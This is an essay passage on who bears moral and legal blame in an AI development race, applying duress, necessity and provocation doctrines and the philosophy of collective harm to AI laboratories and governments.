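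Alexander treats duress in the same way. Frank wants to kill Frida but fears prison, so he visits the Mob, who also want her dead, hoping that they will threaten to kill him unless he does it. They do, and he kills her. Alexander would excuse the killing taken by itself but hold Frank guilty of murder for going to see the Mob. A company that wanted to race anyway, and spread alarm about China to give itself a reason, would be in Frank's position. Most racers are more like the man with the faulty exhaust. Nobody has shown that a company spread alarm for that purpose, though an official who looked into Altman's claim of a Chinese Manhattan Project concluded that it was a sales pitch.

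Burning the field stops the fire, but a developer that speeds up because its rival has sped up may add to the danger. Under Robinson's and Alexander's approach, the developer keeps its plea only if speeding up really was the lesser evil, which is often the point in dispute. Alexander's remark about Alice's duty is also relevant, because a developer that helped to start a race has more reason than a bystander to help end it, for instance by admitting inspectors or offering to slow down if its rivals do.

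Finkelstein and Katz (2008), in *Contrived Defenses and Deterrent Threats*, raise several difficulties for theories that blame the earlier act. Some laws forbid a particular action, and the earlier act may not be that action. A man who has a hypnotist order him to burgle a house does not enter a building by visiting the hypnotist. Similarly, a company does not break a rule against releasing untested models by frightening its rival into racing. Lawyers also usually hold that another person's free choice breaks the chain of causation, and Google and the Chinese government chose their own responses. Finally, the theory needs a limit, because someone who buys a painting in order to destroy it has also arranged a defence, and nobody wants to punish him for it.

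An AI race makes these difficulties worse, because the earlier act is usually lawful. OpenAI broke no law against starting a race when it released ChatGPT, and neither did the White House when it published a plan called *Winning the Race*. If the earlier act is lawful and the later act has a defence, nobody is legally guilty. Refusing the defence avoids this gap. The alternative is to allow the defence but blame people morally for the earlier act, in proportion to the risk they knowingly took, and to outlaw such acts if moral blame is not enough.

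### Provokers and plans

In *Provocateurs*, Ferzan agrees with Alexander about fires but not about fights. In one of her examples, a man shouts racial insults at the funeral of a civil rights leader until the mourners rush at him, and then shoots several of them. The mourners were wrong to attack him, but most people feel he had no right to shoot. Ferzan argues that he gave up the right to defend himself against that attack by knowingly creating the risk of it without good reason. Alexander would let provokers defend themselves because he thinks they are less to blame than people who respond to words with deadly force.

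On Ferzan's account, a person loses only the right to defend himself, and only if he was aware of the risk. Iago, who provokes Othello into murdering Desdemona, would still have the right to stop Othello, and also a duty to do so.

This suggests a difference between companies and governments. A company that races to protect its own market share is defending itself, so if it knowingly and needlessly provoked its rivals, it has little right to complain of what they do. A government that races to protect its citizens is defending people who mostly provoked nobody, and its earlier provocation should not leave them defenceless. The analogy with the man at the funeral is limited, though, because he shoots the people who attacked him, whereas a race also endangers people who never attacked anyone. For them the better comparison is the fire, where the right choice depends on which option does less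 harm.

Finkelstein and Katz prefer to judge a plan as a whole. They are drawn to a theory by the German legal scholar Joachim Hruschka, who holds that everyone has a duty not to burn other people's property and a second duty not to get into a position where they will have to. Breaking the second duty has no consequences by itself, but if harm follows, the person can no longer plead the emergency they created. This answers some of the objections to judging each act separately, because it doesn't treat visiting a hypnotist as burglary.

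They add that losing the defence must be a proportionate penalty. A man who starves himself so that he will have to steal a loaf of bread to survive should perhaps keep his defence anyway, because his life matters more than the loaf or his scheme. By the same reasoning, a government that spoke a little carelessly about a rival should not have to leave its people at the rival's mercy.

Finkelstein and Katz apply the same reasoning to threats. They think a threat to do something normally wrong can be permissible if it is likely to prevent a greater wrong, and that carrying it out may then be permissible as part of the same plan. Christopher (2011), in *Permissible Parts in Impermissible Wholes & Impermissible Parts in Permissible Wholes*, points out that one threat can both deter and provoke. Suppose A warns B, "I will kill you if you steal my property." A knows this will probably deter B but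 hopes it will provoke B into attacking him, so that he can kill B in self-defence. B attacks and A kills him. On their theory, the killing is permissible if the threat is part of a plan to deter but not if it is part of a plan to provoke, and the theory gives no way to choose between the two plans.

Christopher thinks such cases are rare. They are closer to normal in an arms race, because the security dilemma arises when a step could frighten a rival into either caution or arming, and nobody knows which. American officials who restricted chip exports wanted to hold China back and could foresee that China would try harder to make its own chips. Few of them can have wanted that result, so their plan was mostly to deter. But people who disagree about whether the controls were a wise precaution or a provocation will describe the plan differently, and judging the plan as a whole will not settle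 their disagreement.

### What a laboratory could plead

A company's plea of duress usually fails in law before anyone asks who created the pressure, since losing customers is not a threat of violence. Morally, though, we make some allowance for a business that cuts corners to avoid closing. If commercial pressure is any excuse, it matters how much of that pressure the company created and what it knew.

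People had warned of an AI race years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh published a paper in 2018 on the dangers of racing and of talking about a race. In April of that year OpenAI wrote in its charter that it was concerned about late-stage work on AGI becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The company had therefore foreseen that competition might make developers less careful, which would satisfy even Baroness Hale's stricter test.

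OpenAI could answer that ChatGPT was a chatbot built on an existing type of model, not late-stage work on AGI, and that few people expected it to become so popular so quickly. This is a reasonable answer to a charge of recklessness but a weaker one to a charge of negligence, because a company that hurries out a product to beat its rivals ought to expect them to hurry too.

OpenAI's contribution to the race was also substantial in the ordinary sense, given how quickly Google reacted, although OpenAI did not create all of the pressure it has faced since. Under a rule like the one in *Hasan*, OpenAI could not use the pressure to release products quickly as a duress defence. Robinson and Alexander would instead ask what it could safely have done in 2023, once its rivals were moving. They would blame it separately for its haste in 2022, but only for the risks it should have seen at the time.

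Google has a better claim. Its lead in the field frightened OpenAI's founders in 2015, so a rule like Colorado's would count it as a contributor to the race. But Robinson thinks it would be absurd for a man to lose his right to self-defence because the colour he painted his house led an angry neighbour to attack him. Doing good research is a similarly innocent provocation. Google's plea is weak mainly because the threat it faced was a loss of search revenue.

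Anthropic's case is harder because Amodei, its chief executive, has conceded that staying ahead speeds up the whole field, so the company knows it puts pressure on its rivals. Ferzan's provoker loses his rights only if he had no good reason to take the risk. Amodei thinks he has a good reason, which is that a careful company near the front can improve how the others behave. Whether Anthropic can plead duress from its rivals' speed depends on whether he is right. Its invitation to outside evaluators and its six-week delay are the kind of steps that Alexander's duty would require of a company that had added to the danger, but they are small compared with the pressure it still exerts.

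### What a state could plead

Governments have had more warning than companies. In 1978 Jervis described how one country's precautions provoke another's, and American officials had the warnings of 2018 before they imposed the chip controls of 2022 or published *Winning the Race* in 2025. They ought to have known that such steps could alarm Beijing. It is less clear that they did know, because the spiral model predicts that officials will underestimate how threatening they look.

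The United States would lose the plea only if it had helped to cause the threat it cites. There is little evidence that it has caused a Chinese race to superintelligence, because there is little evidence of such a race. On what is publicly known, Johnson's warning about superintelligence is a case of putative duress, so the question is whether his fear is reasonable. Some worry is reasonable, because China could be running a secret programme. Treating the race as a certainty is less reasonable, because China has been slow to buy the best chips on offer.

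Ordinary rivalry with China over AI is real, and the United States did not create most of it, since China's chipmaking fund and its 2017 plan both came before the chip controls. A tribunal that reasoned like the one in LG&E would let the United States cite this rivalry, because nobody has proved that the United States caused it. A tribunal that followed CMS might say that the controls made the rivalry substantially worse. However, the rivalry doesn't excuse much if, as Senator Warner argues, the United States has a safer option. It could compete in chips, robots and military software while requiring companies to test their most powerful models.

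China could make the same plea, with the same weakness. Its officials can point to American export controls, but China's own 2017 plan helped to persuade Americans that they were in a contest. If contributing to the race rules out the plea, neither government can make it. That may be just, but then neither would get any credit for choosing the less dangerous of its remaining options.

Article 25 applies only when a state has broken an international obligation, and no treaty limits how fast a country may develop AI. States have a general duty to take care that activities on their territory do not cause serious harm abroad. That duty could cover a reckless AI programme, but nobody has tested this. Article 25 would matter more under a treaty of the kind Casar wants. A government that broke the treaty because it expected the other side to cheat would have to show that the danger was grave and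 imminent and that it had not helped cause it, as Hungary failed to do.

### People outside the race

An uncontrolled superintelligence could kill people in countries that never took part in the race. The law offers little defence to those who harm such people under pressure. English courts do not accept duress as a defence to murder, even when the killer's own life was threatened. The Model Penal Code justifies choosing an evil only to avoid a greater one. Under article 25(1)(b), a state cannot plead necessity if it seriously harms an essential interest of the international community as a whole, even if it did nothing to cause the emergency.

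Racing imposes a risk, which is not the same as murder, and we accept small risks from other people's activities every day. But a small chance of a very large harm is not a small risk. If racing added one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone, the expected toll would be about 80 million people, most of whom live in neither the United States nor China. A threat to one country's power or prosperity could not outweigh that. People who doubt the danger would have to defend a much lower figure rather than plead that they had no choice.

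A developer could reply that joining the race also protects outsiders, who would be worse off if a careless rival won. Suppose a careless rival racing alone would run a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a careful developer that joined would have an even chance of winning. If competition left the careful developer running a 6 per cent risk and raised the rival's to 12 per cent, the overall risk would be 9 per cent, and joining would make everyone slightly safer. If the two figures were instead 8 and 14 per cent, the overall risk would be 11 per cent, and joining would put everyone in more danger. These figures are invented, and nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

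The calculation also starts with a rival that is already racing. If the developer provoked that rival, outsiders can fairly compare their position with what it would have been without the provocation, when the risk might have been far below 10 per cent. A schoolteacher in Nairobi could accept that the careful company should stay in the race today and still blame it for helping to start it.

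## Who answers for a race that several parties' fears produced

Each party to a race blames the others for forcing it to race. If every plea of duress succeeds, nobody answers for the danger that all of them created. Perhaps nobody is to blame. Otherwise, either each party answers for the danger it added, or all of them answer jointly for the whole danger.

### Whether anybody is to blame

People who think nobody is to blame can appeal to Herbert Butterfield's *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950). Butterfield observed that people in wartime see only the enemy's sins. Long afterwards, the historian often finds two half-right sides, one "perhaps too wilful" and the other "perhaps too proud", caught in a "terrible predicament". He noted that one or two nineteenth-century writers had foretold an age of great wars without knowing which country would be the chief offender.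 Similarly, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh described the dangers of an AI race in 2018 without knowing that OpenAI would rush out a chatbot four years later.

Butterfield believed in the "universality of guilt". He thought such predicaments arose from "the ordinary amount of cupidity and wilfulness", and each side, being only half right, was also half wrong. Hall (2002), in *History, Christianity and diplomacy*, recounts that *Life* magazine attacked him for this belief in 1953. One British critic complained of his "curious conception of Hitler". The critics had a point, because someone who finds guilt on every side can easily overlook how unequal it is. Butterfield also compared statesmen to a student who might steal a valuable manuscript if the college library were badly guarded. That is a good reason to guard the library, but the student would still be responsible for the theft.

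A race can happen without anyone being at fault. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, two reluctant countries both build a weapon although neither has misread anything. A real race would be blameless in this way only if each side's fear was reasonable and neither had an easy way to check it or to reassure the other. Those conditions would also have to last, since a party can enter a race blamelessly and then stay in it out of habit.

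The excuse also assumes that leaders cannot see their predicament. *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* explains that Herz thought adversaries could come to recognise each other's hostility as a defensive response to their own actions. If he was right, leaders who never try are at fault. QOSHE's *Butterfield and the Tragedy of Politics* (2026) concludes that Butterfield's view comes close to giving up on politics, and contrasts him with the historian E. H. Carr, who held that politics requires believing that people can do something about their situation. That belief matters most for people with power. A company chief who calls the race a tragedy may be describing it accurately, but he is one of the few people who could slow it down.

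### Two laboratories

Suppose two laboratories, one in Leeds and one in Turin, each test a new model for six months before releasing it. An investor tells the head of the Leeds laboratory that Turin has stopped testing. Turin publishes its test results every month, so Leeds could easily check, but nobody does. Leeds cuts its own testing to one month and announces a release date. Turin, which had changed nothing, confirms the news and asks Leeds to go back to six months. When Leeds does not answer, Turin cuts its testing to three months, the longest it can test without having to close.

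The threat of closure would not legally be duress, but suppose it is enough morally. Leeds acted under putative duress: it believed it was under threat when it wasn't, and the mistake was unreasonable because checking was easy. Its head can now truthfully say that Turin is rushing too, but Leeds created that pressure itself. Turin is under genuine duress. It did not provoke Leeds, it checked the facts, it tried a safer way out, and it gave up no more testing than it had to. If it had stopped testing altogether, it would have no excuse for skipping the last three months.

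Suppose also that each month of skipped testing adds one in 1,000 to the chance of a serious accident. Leeds skipped five months and Turin three, so the race added eight in 1,000. If Leeds had kept testing, Turin would have too, and the race would have added no danger. If Turin alone had kept testing, the added danger would have been five in 1,000. Leeds therefore made a difference of eight in 1,000 and Turin a difference of three, which add up to 11, more than the eight the race added.

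That arithmetic is correct. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit warned against dividing an outcome into shares. Suppose four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform that raises a lift. Dividing the credit would give each rescuer 25 lives. But if a fifth person is ready to take one rescuer's place, that rescuer does more good by leaving to save ten people elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to blame. Holding Leeds responsible for the whole eight in 1,000 does not clear Turin of its three, so Turin still needs its plea of duress.

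Suppose the investor tells both laboratories the same false story on Monday, and both cut their testing to one month on Tuesday. Each is right that its rival is rushing, but only by luck, since neither checked the story. Neither provoked the other, so neither has yet created the pressure it faces. Each can also say that the other would have rushed anyway.

Parfit discussed a similar case, in which two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither made a difference to whether he died, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. Once each laboratory learns what the other has done, its own haste also becomes part of the reason the other does not stop, and the first to offer a return to six months has the better plea of duress.

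Finally, suppose that a laboratory in Osaka joins the original race a year late and tests its model for three months. Worried about another competitor, Leeds gives up its last month of testing and Turin cuts its testing to two months. The race would have gone on without Osaka, but its arrival raises the added danger from eight in 1,000 to thirteen. Osaka also chose to enter, knowing what the pressure was like. Its excuse is therefore worse than Turin's, unless it had good reason to think that its presence would make the others more careful.

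### The excuse that the race would go on without me

People often use this excuse when they act as part of a large group. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky 2023) discusses an example of Parfit's in which ten thousand people each have a pint of water that they could pour into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men in the desert. One pint adds a ten-thousandth of a pint to each man's share, which is too little for him to feel. Each donor may therefore wonder why he should bother, although together the donors could relieve a great deal of suffering.

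The philosopher Shelly Kagan argues that even if an act probably makes no difference, it may have a small chance of making a large one. If a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25, most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for another crate, so on average each buyer is responsible for one chicken.

The same reasoning applies to laboratories. Suppose that five are racing and that a pause will hold if at least four join. If each of the other four has a 50 per cent chance of joining, there is a 25 per cent chance that exactly three will, in which case the fifth laboratory's choice decides whether the pause holds. If each has only a 10 per cent chance of joining, that falls to 0.36 per cent. But if a pause would reduce the risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone by one percentage point, it would prevent about 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.36 per cent chance of securing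 it would still prevent about 290,000. The calculation assumes that joining a pause that fails does no harm, which people who fear a careless rival would dispute.

Nefsky thinks an act can help towards a result without itself making the difference. In *What is the point of helping?*, Fanciullo argues that Nefsky's account gives the wrong results in some cases and does not identify a genuine reason to act. This disagreement matters less for an AI race than for the water cart, because there are only a few leading laboratories and they watch one another closely. Adding a pint makes hardly any difference to the cart, but every competitor notices when a laboratory brings forward a release.

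The excuse also assumes that the others would race whatever one did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think no actor is guaranteed to race, so they take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to. They add that a party which races may wrongly convince its rival that joint restraint is impossible. If so, the first party cannot fairly cite the false belief it caused as proof that its own choice did not matter.

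### Whether the racers answer together

Members of a gang can answer together for what the gang does. The philosopher Christopher Kutz, as Nefsky summarises him, holds that people act together when each intends to do his part in a joint project. Rival laboratories have no joint project, since each wants to stop the others from winning. The philosophers Wieland and van Oeveren require only that a person adds to something that causes harm once enough people have added to it. Leeds and Turin meet this condition because both add to the stock of poorly tested AI, whatever they intend.

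Nefsky objects that adding to the stock is not enough if the addition does nothing. She imagines a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars each and gives no change. Ten dollars buys two bars, and the last two dollars feed nobody. She also objects to accounts on which people can do their part just by expressing concern, because a banner of support would then count as much as a pint of water. By the same reasoning, a company that signs a statement in favour of slowing down but keeps to its schedule has done very little.

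The philosopher Kahn studies harms caused by many separate, uncoordinated acts. The contributors have no shared way of making decisions, so they are not a group in any ordinary sense, but she argues that they have a duty to organise themselves and stop the harm. The duty makes sense for racers and can apply even to those with a good excuse. Turin did nothing wrong, but it is still adding to the danger and is one of the few parties that could help end it. Leeds has the same duty and more to answer for.

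### Leaders, advisers, lobbyists, employees and successors

Laboratories and governments act through people, who may have different excuses for the same decision. Heads of state and company chiefs have the most to answer for because they can end the race or leave it. A president can bind every company in his country, so he cannot excuse a race between them by saying that one would carry on if another stopped. A company chief cannot bind his competitors, but he can ask for rules that would. If he pays lobbyists to defeat such rules, he is helping to create the competitive pressure he complains about.

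Advisers and intelligence analysts answer for the beliefs behind a policy, even though they do not choose it. In the earlier example, the careless observer put the chance of a determined rival at 46 per cent when the evidence supported 31. A president who trusts that figure makes a reasonable mistake, and the analyst is mainly to blame, unless the president had asked to hear only the worst case. *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (Booth and Wheeler, 2008) quotes advice that states "must assume the worst because the worst is possible". An analyst who follows this advice should say so, because he is no longer reporting what the rival probably intends.

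A lobbyist who spreads a fear he doesn't share has no plea of duress, but a senator he convinces may have one if the senator made a reasonable effort to check the claim. Criminal law commonly treats someone who tricks an innocent person into a crime as though he had committed it himself. Lobbying is usually legal, but a lobbyist who deceives a senator is in a similar moral position. He doesn't gain an excuse if the threat later proves real, because he would have told the same story if it weren't. Most lobbyists probably half believe what they say, so they have a weak plea and good reason to check whether the threat is real.

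An employee can usually say that somebody else would do the work, and the bomb project did continue after Rotblat left Los Alamos. But a laboratory would find it much harder to replace a thousand engineers than one, and more than 1,100 signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement in 2026. Employees can also warn people about hazards that outsiders cannot see. They are responsible in proportion to their influence, so someone who approves a rushed release has more to answer for than someone who runs the payroll.

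A president who inherits a race did not cause the pressure he faces, so his personal plea of duress is stronger than his predecessor's. But the country's plea is no stronger, because a state answers for what its earlier governments did. A successor can also reconsider more easily, since he has no decision of his own to defend. Kennedy came to office having campaigned on the missile gap, and the build-up continued after the evidence for the gap had collapsed.

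According to Booth and Wheeler, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev came to understand how Soviet forces threatened the West during the Cold War, and he offered to remove the most alarming of them. Booth and Wheeler call this ability "security dilemma sensibility", which includes recognising how one's own actions provoke a rival's fear.

### What racers owe to outsiders

Suppose that Turin's hurried model goes wrong and shuts down hospitals in Portugal. Turin and Leeds can argue about which of them caused the race, but the patients should not have to wait for the answer. In many legal systems, a person injured by several wrongdoers can claim the whole loss from any of them, and whoever pays can recover a share from the others. If both laboratories were at fault, the patients could claim full compensation from either one before the laboratories settled their shares.

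The harder question is what Turin owes if its plea succeeds. The hiker who broke into a cabin to escape a blizzard was right to do so, but most people think he should pay for the window. The Supreme Court of Minnesota took this view in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Company* (1910). A crew had kept its ship tied to a dock through a violent storm, and the waves drove the ship against the dock. The court found that the crew had acted prudently but still made the ship's owner pay for the damage.

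International law leaves open whether a state whose plea succeeds must still pay for the material losses it caused, under article 27(b) of the International Law Commission's articles. The commission's commentary reasoned that without the possibility of compensation, a state might shift the burden of protecting its own interests onto innocent third parties. But the commission did not say when compensation was due, and left the parties to agree on it. In the Danube dam case, Hungary accepted that it would have to compensate Slovakia even if its plea of necessity succeeded. Slovakia agreed that this was fair but warned that states might buy their way out of their obligations.

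Tribunals have disagreed about whether a state must pay compensation even if its plea succeeds, mostly in remarks that did not decide the case. The CMS tribunal thought that Argentina would have to compensate investors in that event. A committee that reviewed the award called this a manifest error of law, because article 27(b) leaves the question open. In another case against Argentina, the EDF tribunal made compensation or a return to the earlier position a condition of the plea itself, and its review committee agreed. The LG&E tribunal accepted Argentina's plea and awarded the investors nothing for the period of the emergency. Only about a dozen states have taken a position. Germany, Russia and Britain accepted that a duty to compensate could arise, while France and Chile rejected it.

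In 1795 the British navy seized the *Neptune*, an American ship carrying rice to Bordeaux, and a court sold the cargo to the British government for its invoice price plus 10 per cent. The owner wanted what it would have fetched in Bordeaux. Britain pleaded that it faced a famine, but the commission that heard the claim rejected the plea. One commissioner, William Pinkney, gave his own opinion that Britain might be able to make neutrals sell to it, but not on worse terms than they could have obtained elsewhere. By his reasoning, even a racer that had to endanger outsiders would owe them compensation.

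Compensation for material loss would still leave most of the problem unsolved, because a risk that never comes true causes no such loss, and after a large enough catastrophe nobody would be left to pay. Racers would therefore have to protect outsiders in advance, for example by buying insurance. If an accident would cost outsiders £10 billion, the eight-in-1,000 risk that Leeds and Turin added would justify a premium of £80 million. But no premium can cover extinction, so outsiders should also receive safety results and prompt warnings, and have a say in what risks the racers may take.

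### Duties that continue while the race does

A person can keep acting as if under duress after the pressure has ended. In *United States v. Bailey* (1980), prisoners who had escaped from a jail in Washington said that threats and bad conditions had forced them out. The Supreme Court held that even if duress excused their leaving, they also had to show a genuine effort to give themselves up once the pressure had ended. An AI race also continues for years, so a party that pleads duress should be able to show that the pressure still exists.

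A racer should therefore keep rechecking its belief about its rival. Booth and Wheeler write that interpretation of a rival "must be continuous if it is rational". Suppose that in January a government is 90 per cent sure its rival is racing, and that a racing rival has a 5 per cent chance each month of quietly stopping. If the government learns nothing new, it should be only about 49 per cent sure by the following January. It could schedule reviews and assign them to people who did not write the original estimate. Some officials may worry that open doubt would encourage a determined rival, but a government can review its beliefs in private.

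A racer should also offer signals that a cautious rival could trust, such as admitting inspectors. The party that started the race should go first. Leeds could return to six months of testing and let Turin's staff watch, since Turin has no reason to take its word. But Booth and Wheeler warn that misplaced trust can expose a state to coercion, so no party has to offer a signal if it could not survive a rival ignoring it.

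Finally, a racer should take workable ways out. Some people think a racer's plea of duress weakens each time it refuses one, and the assurance game described earlier supports this view. A government in that game had to be two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back before it would do the same. If inspectors would expose cheating early, holding back alone might score 1.5 instead of 0, and the government would need to be only one-third sure. A government that refuses an exit with good inspection must therefore be much more pessimistic about its rival than one that refuses a bare promise, and it should have evidence for that pessimism.

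Someone who thinks the prize is decisive can reply that no amount of trust would be enough. That is a reason to reject a pause that relies on trust, but not a pause that the parties can enforce. If racing alone scored 5 and cheating carried a penalty of 2, racing alone would be worth 3, as in the original assurance game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point, though they admit that there are few concrete proposals. They also list forms of cooperation that are largely independent of one another, such as joint work on safety techniques and on preventing misuse, so a government may have good reason to refuse a pause but not to refuse these.

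There are also good arguments against counting refusals. A determined rival could offer worthless pauses every year to make the other side look unreasonable. An offer may be designed to keep one side behind, as Chinese officials suspected of the American calls for a slowdown. Refusing a good offer also does not make the threat less real. If a government turned down a fair treaty last year and its rival is now close to building a dangerous weapon, its citizens need protection as much as before.

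The best reply is to judge the refusal separately, as Robinson judged the faulty exhaust separately from the burnt field. The government may protect its citizens now, but its leaders should still answer for having turned down the treaty. They should be blamed more if the treaty offered a safe way out of the race, bound both sides equally and included inspections, and if the government made no counter-offer. Washington and Beijing have agreed to talk about the risks of AI, but as far as is publicly known, neither has offered the other equal limits with inspections, so neither can claim that the other refused them.
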